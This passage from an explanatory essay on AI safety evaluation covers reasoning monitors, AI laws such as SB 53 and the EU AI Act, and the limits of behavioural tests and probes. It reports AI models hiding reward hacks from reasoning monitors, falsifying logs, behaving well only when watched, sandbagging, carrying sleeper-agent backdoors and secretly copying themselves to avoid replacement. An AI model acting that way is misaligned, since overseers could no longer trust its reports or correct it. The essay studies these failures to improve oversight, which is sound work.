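Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, though this doesn't directly measure how many shortcuts the model took. Google also found that features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions themselves. Among the hacks that Google identified, the share not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% at the end.

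Together, these figures give a rough idea of how the number of hacks changed. The last three rows below assume that hacks increased by 26%, as the features associated with them did.

| Measure | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning (beginning = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of hacks with no mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| All hacks (beginning = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
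| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who tracked only the model's words would have reported a 61% improvement, even though the model was cheating about a quarter more. Hacks the model openly mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while those it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

For a monitor that reads only the reasoning, d could be at most 89% at the beginning and 64% at the end. This loss is real but not disastrous, since nearly two-thirds of the hacks were still visible in the reasoning. The misleading trend is worse, because it would have encouraged the developers to continue.

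Google also did a similar run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence. One small run can't show how quickly the same thing would happen in a larger model, or whether it would level off.

### Keeping an instrument out of training

Google now avoids training models directly against its monitors or using the monitors' output as a training signal, according to the passage of its report that Mowshowitz quotes. This rule is sensible, but it rules out the obvious shortcut when a monitor detects misbehaviour, which is to train the model until the monitor stops detecting it.

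The rule also doesn't cover indirect pressure. Training that rewards good behaviour in tests may change what a model writes about those tests, even if nobody scores its reasoning. In an example from Schoen and Nitishinskaya, o3 had a strong incentive to falsify a log. Before safety training, it did so in 95.2% of runs, and it reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9%. In the released version, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have become honest, or it may behave well because of the oversight but no longer write about it. The researchers could not yet tell which. Both explanations fit the test results, but a model that behaves well because of oversight might act differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

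Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning better than others. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. The newer Argon's reasoning is readable by default. Mowshowitz says Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks as a result. This gives some protection against difficult sabotage, where its performance would presumably suffer too, but less against misbehaviour that takes little thought.

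Schoen and Nitishinskaya use models' written reasoning, while it is still readable, to check other ways of detecting when a model recognises a test. If a model writes that it is in a test, researchers have a known case of recognition and can see whether a new method detects it. They can then measure the method's success rate for recognition that models write about, but not for recognition that they never put into words.

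## What AI laws ask tests to prove

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers of the most powerful AI models look for severe risks and report what they find. None of these laws sets a test that a model must pass before release, so complying with them does not certify that a model is safe.

### A duty to test and report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

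California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more detailed. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

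Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define dangerous capabilities, assess risks and use outside assessors. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how far outsiders were involved. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds, and the law doesn't say how sensitive the tests must be.

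SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. So a company that runs weak tests, finds nothing and honestly says so has probably complied. The company may find it harder to defend such a statement as reasonable now that researchers have published how often similar audits miss planted faults.

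Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. But developers can't report deception they don't notice.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the amended RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 share the same core template.

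Illinois also requires large developers to commission independent audits every year from 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its framework. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls these safety audits of AI models, which overstates the requirement. Such an audit could catch a company that skipped tests it had promised to run, but the auditor would confirm that a promised test was run even if that test misses most dangerous models.

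### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments increasingly rely on behavioural tests for claims that such tests cannot support. The paper reviews 21 laws, guidelines and other documents. Seventeen are government or international instruments from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, included for comparison, are an older OECD recommendation, a UN resolution, a vetoed California bill and AI companies' voluntary frameworks.

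One ranking of auditors' access has five levels. At the lowest level, the auditor can only question the model. The second adds documents about the model, the third adds partial access to its workings, such as its activations, and the fourth adds its full weights and training data. The fifth is inspection by a state with legal powers. The audit gap is the difference between the access needed to support a safety claim and the access outside evaluators normally get. Evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute mostly question models and only sometimes get deeper access.

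Seth and Sankarapu also sort claims by the evidence that could support them:

| Claim about a model | Are behavioural tests enough? |
|---|---|
| Its bias or robustness stays within stated limits | Yes |
| It has a particular capability | Yes |
| It has no hidden objective | No, internal evidence needed |
| It does not deceive | No, internal evidence needed |

None of the 21 documents got the best rating throughout. Sixteen got amber, which means outsiders could close the gap if developers gave them structured access. Three got red because the necessary access isn't in use at any scale, and the UN resolution got no rating. Singapore's AI Verify did best because anyone can check most of its claims by running the model, such as how it handles specified inputs.

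The ratings are less well supported than the table of claims. Seth and Sankarapu rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber, though by their own coding both laws accept the same two kinds of evidence, behavioural tests and documents. The red rating depends on reading SB 53 as requiring developers to show that a model has no hidden objectives. The law's provisions on risk assessment require developers to assess risks, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, but never mention hidden objectives. SB 53 also has civil penalties, which the state's attorney general enforces, though Seth and Sankarapu say it has none.

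They acknowledge that a developer can obey SB 53 while the gap remains. This makes their argument less damaging to the laws than the paper's title suggests, but a reader may still mistake "we tested for catastrophic risk and found none" for proof that there is none.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what an AI safety test measured and what claims that measurement supports. For example, if a model finds errors that researchers added to published laboratory protocols, that isn't direct evidence that it could help someone work out why a real experiment failed. If developers answered both questions for every test in the reports that SB 53 requires, readers could judge how well the tests support the claims. This would be a much smaller change than giving auditors access to a model's weights.

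### When two models give the same answers

The basic reason why behavioural tests have limits takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose that a safe model and an unsafe model give identical answers to every input in a set of tests. Let v be any rule that turns a set of answers into a verdict, however clever. Because v receives the same answers from both models,

v(unsafe model's answers) = v(safe model's answers)

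If the safe model passes the test, so does the unsafe one, so a pass doesn't help anyone tell which of the two they have. Under Bayes' theorem, the result multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

Real models answer with some randomness, and their answers are rarely identical, so a version that allows for small differences is more useful. Let δ be the most by which the two models' chances of giving any particular kind of answer differ on a single test. After n independent tests, their chances of passing can differ by at most

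n × δ

If δ is 1 in 100,000 and testers run 1,000 tests, the difference is at most 1 percentage point, so an unsafe model would pass at least 99% of the time if the safe one always did. With a million tests, the formula gives 10, which sets no limit, and a good judge might easily tell the models apart.

The theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also allows for the possibility that a model notices the test. The paper uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for models that have different values but produce the same evidence under a given set of tests. If a model can detect any signal that goes with testing, and is flexible enough to act on it, then good behaviour in the tests shows only that it is one of the models that behave well when tested, some of which may behave badly elsewhere. Those models need not intend to deceive anyone, because a model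 that has merely overfitted to test-like prompts produces the same evidence.

Santos-Grueiro built an example by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The fine-tuned model behaved perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model that behaves this way, but not how often commercial training does.

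Both assumptions are realistic to a degree. Models recognise many tests, and after fine-tuning some have misbehaved only when a prompt contained a certain cue. But the theorem also requires an unsafe model to behave like a safe one throughout the tests, and real unsafe models often don't. Once Anthropic wrote a test resembling the exercises that had gone wrong, it could easily tell Claude Mythos 5 from a safe model. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the dangerous models people build will be impossible to catch.

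### Hiding an ability

SB 53 requires large developers to assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the capability. If the model fails, it may lack the capability, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or it may be underperforming on purpose.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains this asymmetry by what the tester and the model can each distinguish. A pupil with normal sight can pretend not to tell red from green, and a colour-blind examiner has no way to find out. But a colour-blind pupil can't pretend to see the difference, because an examiner with normal sight can check by showing both colours. Passing a test therefore shows that a model can distinguish at least what was tested, but cannot rule out that it can distinguish more.

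When testers suspect that a model is concealing something, pressing it harder may be the wrong response. If the model can tell apart every case that the tester can, it can keep giving the answers the tester expects. Testers would do better to use a judge that makes finer distinctions, or several judges that notice different things. An extra judge or monitor helps only if it can tell apart cases that all the existing ones confuse.

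Mahran concludes that arguing from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability requires assuming that the model cooperated. Seth and Sankarapu are more optimistic and say that behavioural tests are often adequate for setting narrow limits on a capability. The two positions are compatible if the model performed as well as it could, which is reasonable to assume of a weak model but harder to defend for one that recognises tests.

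The partition theory, as Mahran calls it, assumes an ideal agent that carries no memory between tests and can work out and produce any pattern of answers it needs. To imitate a weaker model exactly, the agent would have to reproduce that model's mistakes as well as its successes. Researchers have fine-tuned models to do this approximately, but a sharper judge might spot the remaining differences.

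Testers can also alter the model itself. Mahran cites evidence that adding random noise to a model's weights can expose one that is underperforming on purpose. Noise normally lowers scores, so a score that rises is suspicious. A developer with access to the weights can therefore run a useful check without understanding what the weights do. This is consistent with the theory, which applies to testers who only send questions and read answers.

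### The case for better behavioural tests

Despite these limits, behavioural tests still provide most of the useful evidence. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say that practically all useful safety assessments are currently behavioural, because researchers don't understand models' internals well enough to judge their safety rigorously. They criticise one popular kind of behavioural test, in which researchers describe a situation and ask the model what it would do.

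In their invented example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An AI agent at work would see a stream of lunch plans, office chat, a fire safety policy and an email that mentions an upgrade. It would have to notice the relevant fact, work out what it could do about it and then do it with real tools. An honest-sounding answer to the questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would behave. They admit that their evidence is preliminary, but it fits Anthropic's experience with the model that had learned to cheat, whose good behaviour in conversation didn't carry over to tasks.

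They favour making behavioural tests of agents more realistic rather than abandoning them. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, likewise want testers to change an agent's surroundings and study how it reaches a result, as biologists do with animals. If one negotiator won a discount by persuasion and another won the same discount by threats, a score that records only the discount would rate them equally.

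On standard benchmarks for walking robots, a very simple controller that ignores its sensors competed with sophisticated learned ones. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse while the simple one kept working. The benchmark scores had not revealed this difference, but a further behavioural test did.

This is also a practical answer to the impossibility results, which concern two models that look the same under a given set of tests. Every well-chosen new test shrinks the group of unsafe models that could still pass. But Cherep and colleagues accept that failing to find a capacity doesn't prove it is absent, so better tests alone will not provide the guarantee that the theorems rule out.

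### How well internal inspection works

The proof about identical answers doesn't apply to a tester who can examine a model's activations, because two models can give the same answers but compute them differently. The most common tool for detecting a particular condition is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in the activations.

Probes have scored very well in some experiments. Barez and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey, describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Probes could predict whether something had triggered it with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen triggered case than to a randomly chosen ordinary one,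 so 50% is guessing.)

Seth and Sankarapu cite another experiment, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, on models that concealed things in realistic scenarios. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Their AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

These figures are better than any that auditors have achieved on AuditBench through conversation alone, but the comparison is unfair because the probe researchers knew what they were looking for. They needed examples of deceptive and honest answers to check the probe, and nobody can collect such examples for a hidden aim they haven't thought of.

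A probe that detects active backdoors also works only if something triggers the backdoor. If a tester never mentions 2024, the model computes its safe answer and the probe correctly detects no active backdoor. The probe may therefore be more useful as a monitor on a model in use, where the trigger might eventually appear, than as evidence for certifying the model beforehand.

Once the probe is in use, even a 1% false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. Suppose a model deceives someone in 1 answer out of 1,000. Among 100,000 answers, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 1 alarm in 11 would be real. Someone would have to separate the real alarms from the false ones, probably by reading what the model wrote.

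Barez and colleagues are cautious about broader claims that researchers have looked inside a model and found nothing. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports "no deception circuit", meaning no set of components that produces deception. A deception circuit could still be in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state how much of the model they examined and what tools they used. The percentage is hard to calculate in practice.

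Some tools, such as sparse autoencoders, examine a simplified approximation of the model, so a mechanism missing from the approximation may still exist in the model. Tools can also fail unnoticed. If users start writing in a new style or another language, a feature can stop tracking the concept it used to track, and the monitor will raise no alert.

Even a toy network that does a single mathematical task can be hard to explain. In 2023 researchers described how such networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team found both explanations incomplete and proposed one that covered both. Each explanation had seemed to fit the evidence.

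Access to internals has not reliably helped AI auditors either. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents investigating models did not clearly do better with current tools for inspecting internals than with behavioural tests alone. They conclude that internal inspection should be one of several safeguards rather than a guarantee on its own.

Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability isn't ready to replace behavioural tests, and propose a voluntary trial instead of a legal requirement. A developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. It would support the claim with a probe, an experiment that disables the components responsible for refusing, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the work on secure hardware, using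 minimum standards set in advance, and publish the result even if the claim failed.

Agreement among three kinds of evidence would be more convincing than a good score from one. But Seth and Sankarapu admit that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. They think the probes and smaller versions of the second experiment could run securely today on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet the full set of experiments on the largest models. If such trials fail, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. That seems right, and governments could narrow those claims before the trials are run.

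### Licensing AI like medicines

People often cite medicines as proof that a society can safely use things it doesn't understand. In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, Scherer (2017) notes that Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine before anyone knew that viruses existed, and that researchers still only partly understand how many psychiatric drugs work. Scherer argues that people can accept this ignorance because any hidden dangers "would very likely have been exposed during the testing process."

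That is true of harms that are common, quick and easy to recognise, but much less true of others. A trial of 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including even one person with a side effect that affects 1 in 10,000, and the doctors might not attribute it to the drug. Large numbers of patients don't help if nobody asks about the side effect, as happened with dopamine agonists, which can cause compulsive gambling.

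In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi write that a treatment's unexpected effects often appear only after it leaves controlled trials, so they want monitoring to continue after approval. Seth and Sankarapu suggest that regulation of aircraft and medical devices works partly because people know comparatively well how these products can fail. People know more about how medicines can damage the liver than about how they can change what somebody wants.

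Drug trials still stop most of the drugs that enter them, some because they are dangerous and others because they don't work. A trial also compares treated patients with similar untreated ones, and none of the AI laws requires such a comparison. Its usefulness depends on what it measures. OpenAI compared two groups of users when it tested its sycophantic update, but it measured whether they approved of it.

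Drug licensing requires a company to persuade a regulator, as well as run trials, before it may sell a drug. The regulator can refuse, ask for another study, restrict who takes the drug or order a new warning later. Regulators used these powers to get a proper trial of varenicline. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer decides whether its own results justify a release.

Requiring a licence doesn't make tests better at detecting faults. Regulators approved dopamine agonists without learning that the drugs could cause compulsive gambling. An AI regulator would face the same problem unless it asked how well a developer's tests find known faults. It could, for example, accept a clean audit only from auditors who had recently found a high proportion of planted faults, though this would measure their skill only at finding the kinds of faults that were planted.

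AI also differs from medicine in ways that matter for a licence. A pill doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial, but an AI model might. A pill's chemical formula also stays the same after approval, whereas OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its release. Epstein and Niazi point out that regulators can sometimes approve a near copy of a complex biological drug without a new patient trial, because chemists can compare the two products in great detail and have a good idea which differences matter. AI developers can't yet tell which differences between two versions of a model's weights matter. SB 53 requires a new report for a substantially modified model but lets the developer explain how it decides which changes are substantial.

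In other respects AI is easier to test than a drug. Testers can run the same model millions of times, simulate dangerous situations without hurting anyone and return to an earlier version within a day. Because copies of a model start out identical, testers can also give one copy a cue, withhold it from another and compare the results. A licensing system for AI could demand far more experiments than a drug regulator could, and get the results faster.

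Scherer doubted that an approval system like the one for American drugs would be practical or effective for AI, and expected courts to demand more testing instead. Lengthy testing also favours large companies that can afford it, as he noted of the drug industry. Regulators could keep the burden down by following Epstein and Niazi's proposal to state what uncertainty each piece of required evidence is meant to resolve. For an AI model, that would mean naming the failure each test looks for and how often the test has found it when it was there. A developer could then drop tests that resolve no uncertainty and spend the time on failures that its existing tests would miss.
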